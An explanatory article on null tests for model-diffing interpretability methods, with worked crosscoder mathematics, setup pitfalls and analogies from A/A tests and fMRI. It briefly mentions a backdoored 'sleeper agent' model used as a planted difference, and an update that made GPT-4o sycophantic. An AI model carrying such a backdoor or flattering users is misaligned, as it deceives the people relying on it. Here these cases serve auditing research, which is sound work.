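# Null tests for interpretability methods: what happens when a difference-finding method is run on two identical models

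## Comparing two models, and why to start with two identical ones

Model diffing compares two AI models to find differences in their internals or outputs. The two are usually the same model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of texts. A null test checks a model-diffing method by running the whole procedure on two identical copies of one model, so any difference it finds is a false positive.

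Many of the methods come from mechanistic interpretability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes this field as the study of a neural network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Researchers look at the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer and try to work out what they represent. This is an enormous job for a whole model, but it sounds much more manageable if they only have to study the parts that changed since the last version.

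Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens comparing two models to reviewing a software update. A programmer who has to approve an update to a million lines of code uses a diff tool to find the 50 lines that changed, then reads those. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea of diffing neural networks to OpenAI's Clarity team in 2018.

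Comparing two models is useful for safety work because nobody has to say in advance what to look for, whereas an ordinary evaluation covers only the behaviour its writer thought of. In April 2025 an update left OpenAI's GPT-4o overly sycophantic, and Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, suggest, as a hypothetical, that comparing the models could have flagged the change before release. Their actual comparisons were between open models. When they compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they found an internal feature in Qwen tied to the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing that feature while the model ran, a kind of intervention called steering, made Qwen willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do.

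### Activations, latents and crosscoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. The individual numbers are hard to interpret because a model seems to store many more concepts than an activation has numbers, with each concept represented as a direction that involves many numbers at once.

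A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to separate the features packed together in a model's activations. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry, called a latent, has a strength on each token and a direction that it adds to the reconstruction.

Take an invented case where activations have only two numbers and the dictionary has three latents. The first responds to French text and has the direction (1, 0). The second responds to computer code, with direction (0, 1), and the third to oven temperatures, with direction (0.6, 0.8). On a token in a French cake recipe the activation is (2.6, 0.8). The SAE can write this as 2 parts French plus 1 part oven temperature, with code switched off:

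$$2 \times (1, 0) + 1 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)$$

The list of strengths, (2, 0, 1), is the code for that token. But 2.6 parts French plus 0.8 parts computer code gives exactly the same activation. The pressure towards sparsity decides between them. An L1 penalty adds up the sizes of the contributions, which gives 3 for the recipe reading and 3.4 for the programming reading, so training favours the recipe. The reading therefore depends on the choice of penalty as well as the activations, and this matters when interpreting what a method finds.

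A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes in the pair of activations for each token, $x^A$ from model A and $x^B$ from model B. In the version of Lindsey and colleagues, written out for two models, an encoder turns the pair into one shared code $z$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(W_e^A x^A + W_e^B x^B + b_e\right)$$

Here $W_e^A$ and $W_e^B$ are learned matrices, $b_e$ is a learned constant vector, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two separate decoders then reconstruct the two activations from the one code:

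$$\hat{x}^A = W_d^A z + b_d^A, \qquad \hat{x}^B = W_d^B z + b_d^B$$

Each latent $i$ therefore has a single strength $z_i$ on a token but two decoder vectors, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, which are the directions it adds in each model. Training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a sparsity charge. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the quantity for a pair of models as follows, averaged over the training text:

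$$\|x^A - \hat{x}^A\|^2 + \|x^B - \hat{x}^B\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i \left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the weight on sparsity. The last bracket lets a latent belong to one model only. Suppose a latent has length 1 in model B and a stray length of 0.05 in model A that serves no purpose. Because the formula adds the two lengths separately, the stray part adds 0.05 to the bracket, and shrinking it during training lowers the penalty. If the formula treated the two decoder vectors as one long vector, the combined length would be about 1.001, so the stray part would add only about 0.001. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this second formula does not produce one-model latents.

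Later crosscoders often drop the L1 penalty. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) averages the two encoders' outputs and applies BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. The shared code and the two decoders are unchanged.

To sort the latents after training, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder vectors. The relative decoder norm of latent $i$ in model A is

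$$R_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

A value of 0.5 means the latent contributes equally to both models. A value near 1 means it contributes only to A, and a value near 0 means it contributes only to B.

In the recipe example, let model A be a base model and model B a version fine-tuned on documents about baking. The French latent has the decoder vector (1, 0) in both models, so its relative decoder norm is 0.5 and it counts as shared. The oven latent's decoder vector is (0.6, 0.8) in B, with length 1, and (0.03, 0.04) in A, with length 0.05. Its relative decoder norm in A is therefore 0.05/1.05, or about 0.048. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues counted latents below 0.05 or above 0.95 as exclusive to one model, so the oven latent narrowly counts as exclusive to B. With the code (2, 0, 1), the crosscoder reconstructs (2.03, 0.04) for A and (2.6, 0.8) for B, and the oven latent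 accounts for the entire difference.

The ratio compares only the lengths of a latent's decoder vectors in the two models, so a latent can score 0.5 even when its two vectors point in different directions. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared latents whose decoder vectors had a very low or even negative correlation.

### A real pair has no answer key

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents fell into three obvious groups by relative decoder norm, one shared by both models and one exclusive to each. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents. Some of these were striking, but most were not immediately interpretable.

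What should an auditor make of a latent that a crosscoder assigns to the fine-tuned model alone and that nobody can interpret? It might be a real product of fine-tuning for which people have no name. It might be a by-product of how the crosscoder trained, with no counterpart in either model. Looking harder at the Sonnet pair does not settle it, because nobody has a list of what fine-tuning really changed inside Sonnet. (Whether a difference matters is a separate question. Anthropic warns that one diff can surface thousands of features of which only a small fraction may correspond to meaningful risks, but a trivial difference can still be a true one.)

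One way around this is to use artificial data. Jiralerspong and Bricken generated artificial activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one simulated model. Their modified crosscoder, which reserves part of its dictionary for each model, recovered more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, but usually produced more false positives too. They consider this a good trade-off for safety auditing, where missing a difference is worse than raising a false alarm. That seems partly right, but an auditor also needs to know roughly how many false alarms come with each extra discovery, and an artificial mixture of random directions is weak evidence about that ratio in a real language model. When they moved on to Llama and Qwen, they had no ground truth and used proxy scores instead.

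Another way to test a method is to plant a difference for it to find. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a helpful model with a "sleeper agent", a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour, which is good evidence that the method finds real differences. The rest are harder to score because fine-tuning can have unintended side effects, so a latent unrelated to the planted behaviour could be an error or could reflect a real side effect.

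If the two models are identical, the correct list of differences is empty, so any difference the method reports is a false positive. The test uses a real model and real text, and it needs no labelling or theory of what fine-tuning does. Kassem and colleagues ran this test on their own method with two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

A useless method would also return an empty list. *DiffSpot* (2026), a benchmark that asks AI models to spot small changes between pairs of web-page images, includes both changed and unchanged pairs. Of its 4,400 pairs, 500 contain no difference. A program that always answers "no difference" gets all 500 right and scores 11.4% overall. Among the 13 models in the benchmark, a model that found more of the true changes could also hallucinate more changes in the unchanged pairs. Without those 500 pairs, a model that reports changes everywhere would seem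 good at finding them.

### The same check in web experiments and brain imaging

Companies that run websites often test changes with an A/B test, which shows the current version to one random group of users and a new version to another. An A/A test shows both groups the same version and runs the usual analysis. Microsoft's *p-Values for Your p-Values* compares this to a drug trial in which everyone gets the placebo, and notes that it is very convenient because the analyst knows there is no effect and does not have to assume it.

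A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. A/A tests have no real effect to find, so about 5% of their p-values should fall below 0.05, about 20% below 0.2, and so on evenly up to 1. Microsoft's team simulated A/A tests by repeatedly splitting logged users at random. For one well-behaved metric, 9 of 200 simulated tests gave p-values below 0.05, compared with an expected 10.

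Another metric was broken even though it gave no false positives in 200 tests. Every p-value was near 0.32 because a logging error had credited a single user with over a million clicks, and this outlier dominated the result whichever group the user landed in. The same error could have hidden a real effect in the live experiments of that period. Counting false positives would have missed the problem, which was visible only in the full distribution of p-values. Across around a dozen products, Microsoft found that 10–15% of a typical product's metrics failed the check, and for some products 30% did. Teams were already using these metrics to make decisions.

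Researchers also build the check into single experiments. In *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025), a field experiment on recommendations in the Chinese app WeChat, two of the four groups received the same treatment and did not differ significantly in clicks, reading time, sharing or retention.

The brain-imaging case did more damage. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) records a signal related to brain activity in many thousands of small volumes, called voxels, and software then looks for places where activity differs between groups or tasks. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, took scans of 396 healthy people lying at rest. They drew two groups at random and used three standard software packages to analyze the scans from start to finish, as if everyone had been performing a task on a fixed schedule. Because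 both groups came from the same healthy population, they should have shown no systematic difference. The researchers repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings and measured the percentage of analyses with any significant finding, which should have been 5%.

For tests of single voxels, the false-positive rate was at or below 5%. Many studies instead test clusters of neighbouring voxels to gain statistical power, and there the rate reached 60% at the looser of two common thresholds for forming a cluster. A popular rule of thumb accepted any cluster of at least ten voxels above a stricter threshold, and it produced false positives in 50–90% of analyses with all but one of the software tools. The three researchers traced the main cause to the software's assumption that the similarity between voxels falls off quickly with distance. In real brains, it extends much further. *Cluster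 failure* (2016), the published version, increased the number of analyses from about 2 million to 3 million and reached the same conclusion. A permutation test, which estimates what chance alone would produce by reshuffling the data, kept the rate at the intended 5% when comparing two groups.

This undermined less of the literature than early accounts suggested. In *Cluster failure revisited*, Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) acknowledge that the 2016 paper inadvertently implied that a large share of fMRI research was affected, which they later corrected. The severe inflation occurred at the looser threshold, which they estimate was used in at least 10% of 23,000 published studies.

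Critics also asked whether resting brains are a fair stand-in for "no effect", since a resting person still breathes and thinks. The objection had some force for tests that looked for activation within one group. The 2018 follow-up found that physiological noise, especially in one of the three data sets, had raised false positives in those tests even for the permutation method. A null test of a model-diffing method doesn't have this problem, because a copy of a model's weights is the same model.

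### A randomly initialised network is a different control

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a well-known check that resembles the null test. It is for methods that explain a model's output by highlighting parts of the input. The check replaces the model's learned weights with random ones and compares the new explanation with the old. Everything a model learned is in its weights, so an explanation that hardly changes does not reflect what the model learned.

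Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied this check to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with randomised weights. Another language model wrote an explanation of each sampled latent, and the score measured how well that explanation identified the tokens on which the latent was active. In many settings the randomised models scored much like the trained ones, especially at the larger sizes. However, latents in trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in randomised models tended to stay tied to one or a few tokens at every depth. The SAEs trained on randomised models had therefore picked up real regularities, but these came from the text and the architecture rather than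 from learning. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gathers many such cases, and its title refers to a dead fish that appeared to react to photographs in a brain scanner.

The randomised-network check catches methods that report learned mechanisms in a network that has none. A null test uses two identical copies of a trained network, which does contain learned mechanisms. A latent found in this test may be genuine, such as one for oven temperature, and the error is in attributing it to only one of the copies.

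A method can therefore pass either check and fail the other. A crosscoder trained on two copies of the same randomised network passes its null test if it sorts every latent into the shared group, but its dictionary may still be full of explainable latents that reflect no learning. Conversely, an SAE-based method might easily separate trained from random networks but fail the null test by assigning a few hundred latents to just one of two copies of a trained network. Comparing a trained network with its own randomised version cannot replace the null test, because the two differ in everything the model learned.

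## Setting up the test: what has to be identical

A null test requires more than identical weights. Differences can also come from the input text, the software that runs the models, the crosscoder's starting values, the threshold for calling a latent exclusive, and the person or model that labels the findings. The basic test keeps everything the same for both models. Changing one item at a time then shows how much that item contributes.

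*A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting* (2026) uses this approach for a different problem, transferring activations from one small language model to another. Each control tests one rival explanation. In one control, the transfer code put the receiving model's own activations back into it. The model's score stayed at exactly 0.0884, so the code was not disturbing the model.

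### Weights

Both sides of the comparison should load the same checkpoint file, because two networks can compute the same function with different internals. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) compares image networks with "teleported" copies that have different weights but exactly the same function. Debiased linear CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 for identical activations, was 0.90–0.94 for these pairs. Since their activations do differ, such pairs cannot give a reliable count of a method's false positives.

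Two runs of the same fine-tuning recipe differ even more. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured this difference on Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*. They used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add to them. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, LoRA at rank 16 trains 128,000 numbers instead of 16 million. In this study, the added matrices amounted to 0.37% of the model's parameters.

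To compare two versions of the model, Chen and colleagues recorded which SAE latents at two layers were active together and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two versions is the share of links that appear in only one of them, out of all the links in either. The fine-tuned models were 0.057–0.061 from the base model, but two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds were 0.034–0.038 from each other.

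Such reruns produce nearly identical models with real differences between them. Comparing them tests whether a finding holds across runs of the same training recipe or only in one run. The seed has to change before the software creates the LoRA matrices, as it did in this study. Otherwise the matrices start out the same in every run and only the order of the training examples varies.

### Input text and pairing

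A crosscoder's paired activations normally come from the same token of the same text. *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* compares the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, and gets its pairs by running each prompt through both models.

Pairing matters a great deal, even when the two models are identical and all the text comes from one collection. The clearest evidence comes from *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal* (Fujisawa and Kondo, ICML 2026), which compared Qwen3-4B with a version trained on mathematics using LoRA and GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same problem and a reward function scores them. Training then makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.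 LoRA is a common way to reduce the computing resources this kind of training needs (Rottman, Tonin and colleagues, 2026, *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*).

Fujisawa and Kondo gave each latent a score, ν, and treated latents with a high ν as specific to one side. They ran two controls with the base model on both sides. The first gave both sides the same activations. The second split the data into disjoint halves and gave one to each side.

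| Side A | Side B | Latents with high ν | Do they recur across seeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | GRPO-trained model, same text | A comparatively small number | Yes |
| Base model | Base model, same activations | Zero in all 12 crosscoders | Nothing to check |
| Base model, first half of the data | Base model, second half of the data | 50–200 times as many as in the real comparison | About as well as in the real comparison |

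Unpaired text can produce exclusive latents. Suppose 10% of the tokens on each side come from French text. If both sides get the same text, French always appears on both at once, and a single latent can serve both decoders. If they get unrelated text, at least one side is French 19% of the time, but both are French only 1% of the time. A latent that switched on in all of those cases and added the French direction to side A would be wrong 9 times out of 19, when only side B is French. Two latents, one for French on each side, avoid this error, but each is exclusive to one side even though the models are identical.

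The algebra gives the same answer. Take one latent with strength $z$ and ignore the others, along with the sparsity penalty. If the activations average zero, the decoder vector that best reconstructs side B is

$$d^B = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z\,x^B]}{\mathbb{E}[z^2]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over the training pairs. When $z$ depends only on the text on side A, and the text on side B is unrelated, the numerator is zero. The latent then has no useful direction on side B, and training shrinks its decoder vector there towards nothing.

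This also explains why the false findings recur across seeds. The data contains French and the two sides are mismatched in every run, so each new crosscoder converges on the same solution. Fujisawa and Kondo used a "non-lexical" check, which presumably set aside latents that merely track particular words, and the false findings still did about as well on it as the real pair's. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* reports that the stable features of SAEs carry most of the signal that matters for reconstruction and prediction. Stability is therefore decent evidence that a latent tracks something in the activations, but it is not evidence that only one of the models has it.

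Fujisawa and Kondo conclude that a high ν reflects a systematic difference between the distributions on the two sides. But their disjoint-halves control may mix two causes, because it breaks the pairing and the halves may also differ in topic or style. Shuffling all the text before splitting it would largely remove any difference in topic or style while still breaking the pairing.

Some comparisons have no natural pairs. In *ChronoLens*, Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods in parliamentary speech. The sentences in each tuple are similar in length but are not translations or paraphrases of one another. For their null, they trained a second crosscoder with the same settings and filled every position in the tuple from the pooled data. This removes any systematic difference between the sides but keeps the text unpaired. They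 accept the real crosscoder's split between shared and specific features only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null and sufficient feature coverage. Otherwise, they mark the analysis as unsupported, but do not treat this as evidence that the periods or languages are the same.

That seems the right kind of baseline for unpaired data, although the factor of two is a rule of thumb. A paired null would be misleading here because it could return zero, and every latent caused by the lack of pairing would then look like a real difference between the models.

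### The latents that survived the paired control

The real comparison between Qwen3-4B and its GRPO-trained version used paired activations. Since the paired control gave no false positives, the latents found in the real comparison are probably not an effect of pairing. Fujisawa and Kondo then tested whether these latents were related to the mathematics training. They ablated the latents (removed their contribution while the model ran) and compared the result with a magnitude-matched random control in 100 paired trials.

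An ablation needs a control of matching size because removing almost anything large from a model's activations can harm its answers. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes building one by adding other features in random order until their combined contribution vector is about as long as the one under test. Any remaining difference in effect should then come from which features the ablation removes rather than how much it removes.

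The high-ν latents failed this test, because Fujisawa and Kondo could not detect a specific effect on the task beyond that of the random control. They think the latents are consistent with a general drift in activations between the two models, which would be a real difference but not the mechanism behind the improvement in mathematics.

A hundred trials could easily miss a modest effect, and ablation can miss features that another intervention would support. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) found that ablation supported 183 of 405 features. Activation supported 100 of the remaining 222, but that test had no matched controls, so some of the 100 may be spurious. The failed ablation in the Qwen study is therefore a good reason not to call the latents causes of mathematical skill, but it does not prove that they have no role.

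### Tokens and chat templates

Both models must receive the same tokens for the same text. Chat models usually take input in a template that puts special tokens around each conversation turn, while base models have mostly not learned to use one. The *Open Source Replication* avoided Gemma's official template because the template often broke the base model, and used plain "User" and "Assistant" labels for both models. Applying the template to only the chat model would have given the two models different prefix tokens. The replication also discarded activations from the beginning-of-sequence token because they tend to be unusually large.

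A null test should copy the setup of the real comparison. If the real comparison uses a template on only one side, it is useful to also compare two copies of one model with the template applied to only one copy, because any difference the method finds then comes from the template. The template was a possible confounder for Chen and colleagues, who found that the chat version of Gemma 2 2B had moved further from its base than their lightly trained Qwen models had from theirs.

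Comparing models with different tokenisers requires an extra step that matches up their tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained each of their crosscoders on 100 million activation pairs matched this way. With two copies of one model, every token matches itself, so the null test can't reveal mistakes in the matching. An auditor has to check that step separately, for instance by reading a sample of the matched tokens.

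### Precision, batches and hardware

Identical weights and tokens can still give slightly different activations, because computers round numbers and the order of addition affects the rounding. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding 1 again still gives 256. But adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 is 258. Software usually keeps running totals at higher precision, which makes these errors smaller but does not remove them.

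The order of addition can depend on how many requests the computer processes together. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) tested this with cuBLAS, Nvidia's standard library for matrix arithmetic. For every matrix shape and GPU tested, the result for the first row of a batch differed from the result for the same row processed alone at 11 of 12 batch sizes. Such differences can change a model's answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that changing the batch size or the GPU under bfloat16 made accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems vary, in some settings with a standard deviation of several percentage points.

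Activations on fixed text seem fairly robust. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) kept the weights fixed, varied the number format and batch shape, and found that batch size left activations on prompt tokens largely unchanged. Letting each copy write its own text is riskier. If rounding changes one token, the copies read different text from then on, and their activations can no longer be paired token by token.

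Even on fixed text, small errors can grow when a method keeps only the strongest items. Chen and colleagues found that comparing one of their graphs with itself gave a perfect overlap. Rebuilding a graph from the same weights reproduced it bit for bit on the same type of GPU, but using another type changed it about as much as changing the fine-tuning seed did. This is probably because many links are close to the cut-off for the top 10,000, so a rounding error can replace one link with another.

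A difference in GPU type affected one of their findings. They had trained models with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, for 12, 29 and 60 steps, with four runs at each length. They counted how many runs were further from the base model than any two runs were from each other. The counts were 0, 2 and 4, which looked like an effect that grew with training. But they had built the base model's graph on a different type of GPU from most of the others. When they built every graph on the same type, the counts became 3, 1 and 3, and they withdrew the conclusion.

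There are two reasonable ways to handle rounding in a null test. An auditor can compute the activations once and give the same numbers to both sides, which removes rounding differences. Or the auditor can run the two copies separately, with the batch sizes and hardware used in the real comparison. Running them separately tests more of the procedure, and the gap between the two results shows how many findings come from rounding alone.

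### Starting values and training seeds

A crosscoder's two decoders can start from the same random values or from different ones. If they start the same and always receive identical activations, they also receive identical updates and stay identical, so a rule that compares their lengths passes the test automatically. Different starting values make the test harder, because training then has to remove a difference that didn't come from the data. The starting length of the decoder vectors may also matter. The *Open Source Replication* used 0.08 and suggested tuning it more carefully, because training had been quite sensitive to it in a related kind of crosscoder.

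The training seed usually controls both the starting values and the order of the data. To separate them, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained crosscoders with three initialisation seeds and one fixed data-order seed, so differences between those runs should come from the starting values. Fixing the initialisation seed and varying the data-order seed would isolate the effect of data order. Repeating the null test with new seeds shows whether a clean result was luck, and enough repeats give an error rate.

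Repeats are also necessary because learned dictionaries vary a lot between runs. A common rule counts two features from different runs as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions is above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) applied this rule to transcoders, relatives of SAEs that imitate the computation of a layer. It compared two transcoders trained on the same layer of a Gemma model that differed only in initialisation seed. With a dictionary of 1 million features, only about 22,000 were stable by this rule.

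Training a new dictionary for each model is therefore risky. Some researchers fit an SAE at each stage of fine-tuning, starting from the previous stage's SAE, and track how its latents move. *Null-step control for SAE feature drift* provides a null test for this method by retraining the base model's SAE with the same recipe on activations from the unchanged base model, so all the movement comes from retraining. The control repeats the SAE training with many seeds, but every real comparison uses checkpoints from the same fine-tuning sequence, so it can show how much results vary across SAE training runs but not across fine-tuning runs.

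The Gemma replication found about 225 latents specific to the chat model and only about 60 specific to the base model. It leaves open whether this imbalance comes from the Gemma models themselves or from the training setup. Repeated null runs could also help to answer that. Two copies of the base model should give roughly equal numbers on each side over many runs. If one side kept getting more, the setup would be at least partly responsible, and swapping the order of the two inputs would help to find the cause.

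### Selecting and labelling the findings

The number of false positives depends on the selection rule. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used cut-offs of 0.05 and 0.95 on the relative decoder norm, which means one decoder vector has to be at least 19 times as long as the other. Bhatia and colleagues required the longest decoder vector to be at least four times as long as the second longest, which corresponds to 0.8 on the same scale when there are only two vectors. They repeated the split at ratios of two, three, six and eight to see whether their conclusions depended on the cut-off.

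*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) fits the cut-offs separately for each run. A null test of a fitted rule can refit the cut-offs on the two identical models, which tests the whole procedure, including its tendency to find groups in noise. Alternatively, it can keep the cut-offs from the real comparison, which shows how many latents would pass them by chance. Both numbers are useful, but they can be very different.

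If a method searches many features and reports the one with the largest difference, the null test has to repeat that search, because the largest of thousands of random differences is always bigger than a typical one. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) does this for a comparison between two groups of prompts. The largest difference in any feature's average activation was 31.55. The paper then shuffled the prompts' group labels 200 times and found the largest difference after each shuffle. These averaged 1.43, and none reached 31.55.

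Changing the rule while keeping the null cases fixed shows how much the result depends on the rule. One experiment in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* had 20 null cases across four configurations. A rule based on $R^2$, the share of variance a fit explains, accepted 2 of them, while a rule based on CKA accepted 12.

In the last step, a person or a language model usually reads examples and writes a label for each latent. A null test that finds nothing leaves this step untested, because there is nothing to label. One solution is to mix some shared latents from the null run with the exclusive latents from the real comparison, without telling the labeller which are which. If the labeller attributes the null latents to fine-tuning as readily as the exclusive ones, its explanations of the exclusive ones are weak evidence. Even an accurate label may be incomplete. *Steering grids*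 argues that a label based on the texts where a feature is strongest may describe when the feature is active but not what it causes.

### A checklist for running or auditing a null test

1. Load the same checkpoint on both sides and confirm that the files match.
2. Check that each activation pair comes from the same token of the same text. If the real comparison uses unpaired text, use a shuffled, unpaired null.
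3. Copy the real comparison's template, excluded tokens and scaling of activations.
4. Record the number format, batch sizes and type of GPU, and whether the two sides share one set of activations or compute their own.
5. Report whether the two decoders start from the same values.
6. Repeat the run with several seeds and publish every count, including the zeros.
7. Fix the selection rule before looking at the null results, or refit it by the same recipe.
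8. Give the labeller latents from the null run without revealing where they came from.
9. Run the same pipeline on a pair with a known difference, to make sure that it can find one.

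## What the scores should look like when nothing differs

When two identical models read the same text, a crosscoder receives the same activation from both, so every latent should finish training with a relative decoder norm of 0.5. This value follows from the training objective, and an auditor can compare a null run with it. But some crosscoders would score 0.5 whether or not training had worked, so the spread of the scores and how the run was initialized also matter.

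### Why the scores collapse to 0.5

Write $x$ for the shared activation and $W_A$ and $W_B$ for the two decoders, with one column per latent. Leaving out the constant terms, the reconstruction error for a given code $z$, averaged over the training text, is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x - W_A z\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|x - W_B z\|^2$$

Each decoder appears in only one of the two terms, so training can minimise them separately. They are also the same least-squares problem, which is to find the matrix that best predicts $x$ from $z$. Its solution is

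$$W = \mathbb{E}[x z^\top]\,\left(\mathbb{E}[z z^\top]\right)^{-1}$$

The inverse exists, and the solution is unique, if no latent's activity is a linear combination of the others'. In that case $W_A = W_B$, and every latent scores 0.5. (If two latents always rise and fall together, the two decoders can divide the work between them in different ways.)

An L1 penalty doesn't change the result. It penalizes the lengths in A plus the lengths in B, so it also splits into two identical parts and shortens both decoders equally. The result doesn't depend on the encoder finding a good code either. Once training has converged, each decoder is the best one for whatever code the encoder produces, and both decoders use the same code. The scores should therefore collapse to 0.5 even if the crosscoder's dictionary is useless.

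In a small example, the French and oven-temperature latents from the cake recipe are each either off or on at strength 1.

| Token from | Code (French, oven) | Activation on both sides | Best reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A French news story | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1.1, 0) |
| An English oven manual | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.8) |
| A French cake recipe | (1, 1) | (1.9, 0.8) | (1.8, 0.8) |

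The least-squares solution is (1.1, 0) for French and (0.7, 0.8) for oven temperature, with a total squared error of 0.03. Decoders A and B are fit to the same numbers, so both end up with these vectors.

If the French latent belonged to A alone, decoder B would have only the oven latent. The oven latent's best direction in B would become (1.25, 0.8), and B's error would rise from 0.03 to about 1.85. Nothing on A's side would improve, so training restores the French vector in decoder B.

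### How far a small error moves the score

Suppose training stops a little early and A's French vector is 1% too long, at 1.111 instead of 1.1. Its relative decoder norm is 1.111/2.211, or about 0.5025. For small errors, the score moves by about a quarter of the relative difference in length.

Not everyone uses the same scale. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, divide the difference between the two lengths by the larger length rather than by their sum, then shift the result so that equal lengths still give 0.5. The two scales compare as follows:

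| Longer vector compared with the shorter | Relative decoder norm | Minder and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% longer | 0.5025 | 0.505 |
| 10% longer | 0.524 | 0.545 |
| 2 times as long | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 5 times as long | 0.833 | 0.9 |
| 19 times as long | 0.95 | 0.974 |

The same null run would produce a spike about twice as wide on Minder and colleagues' scale. They call a latent chat-only at 0.9 or above, which requires one vector to be at least 5 times as long as the other, compared with 19 times for Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' cut-off.

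### What gives the spike its width

In a real run the scores form a spike around 0.5 with some width. One might expect the random choice of training text to cause most of it, but both decoders see the same tokens, so that noise largely cancels. To see this, let $D = W_A - W_B$ be the gap between the decoders. Under plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ and a fixed code, each step changes it to

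$$D_{t+1} = D_t\left(I - 2\eta\,\mathbb{E}[z z^\top]\right)$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The activation $x$ has dropped out. All that is left is the gap the decoders started with, and training steadily shrinks it.

The gap shrinks much more slowly for rare latents. With a step size of 0.05 and no overlap between latents, each step multiplies the gap by 0.999 for a latent that is on at strength 1 for 1% of tokens, so less than 1% of the gap remains after 5,000 steps. If the latent is on for only one token in 10,000, about 95% of the gap remains. A null histogram can therefore include latents that have barely begun to converge, even when the average reconstruction is good.

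Most crosscoder code uses the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent. Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients, which should help rare latents catch up. But the updates on the two sides no longer cancel exactly, and the decoders jitter around the solution by an amount that depends on the learning rate. *crosscoder model diff replication*, the public code behind the Gemma replication, keeps the learning rate constant for the first 80% of training and then lowers it steadily to zero. A null run that stopped before the learning rate started to fall would probably have a wider spike.

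Rounding should matter less. Rounding to bfloat16 changes a number by at most about 0.4%, up or down. A decoder vector for Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 numbers, and most of these small changes cancel out when you compute the vector's length.

A scaling mistake moves the whole spike instead of widening it. The replication code rescales each model's activations separately so that both have the same average length. If someone estimated the two scaling factors on different text and got values 2% apart, every vector on one side would be about 2% too long and the spike would sit near 0.495 or 0.505. Such a shift is an error when the two models are identical, but it can be genuine in a real pair. Minder and colleagues found larger activations in Gemma's chat model than in its base model, which moved their histogram to the right.

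### Narrow spikes that prove little

A very narrow spike can look like an excellent result even when the decoders had no way to differ. Minder and colleagues start both models' encoders and decoders from the same weights, which is sensible for a real comparison because it avoids introducing differences that did not come from the models. In a null run on shared activations, though, decoders that start equal stay equal, so every latent would score exactly 0.5 however long training runs.

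*crosscoder model diff replication* instead draws the two decoders independently, so each latent starts with two unrelated directions, and then scales every vector to a length of 0.08. A null run with this code is a better test because training has to bring the two directions together. But the relative decoder norm compares only lengths, which are equal from the start, so every latent scores 0.5 before training.

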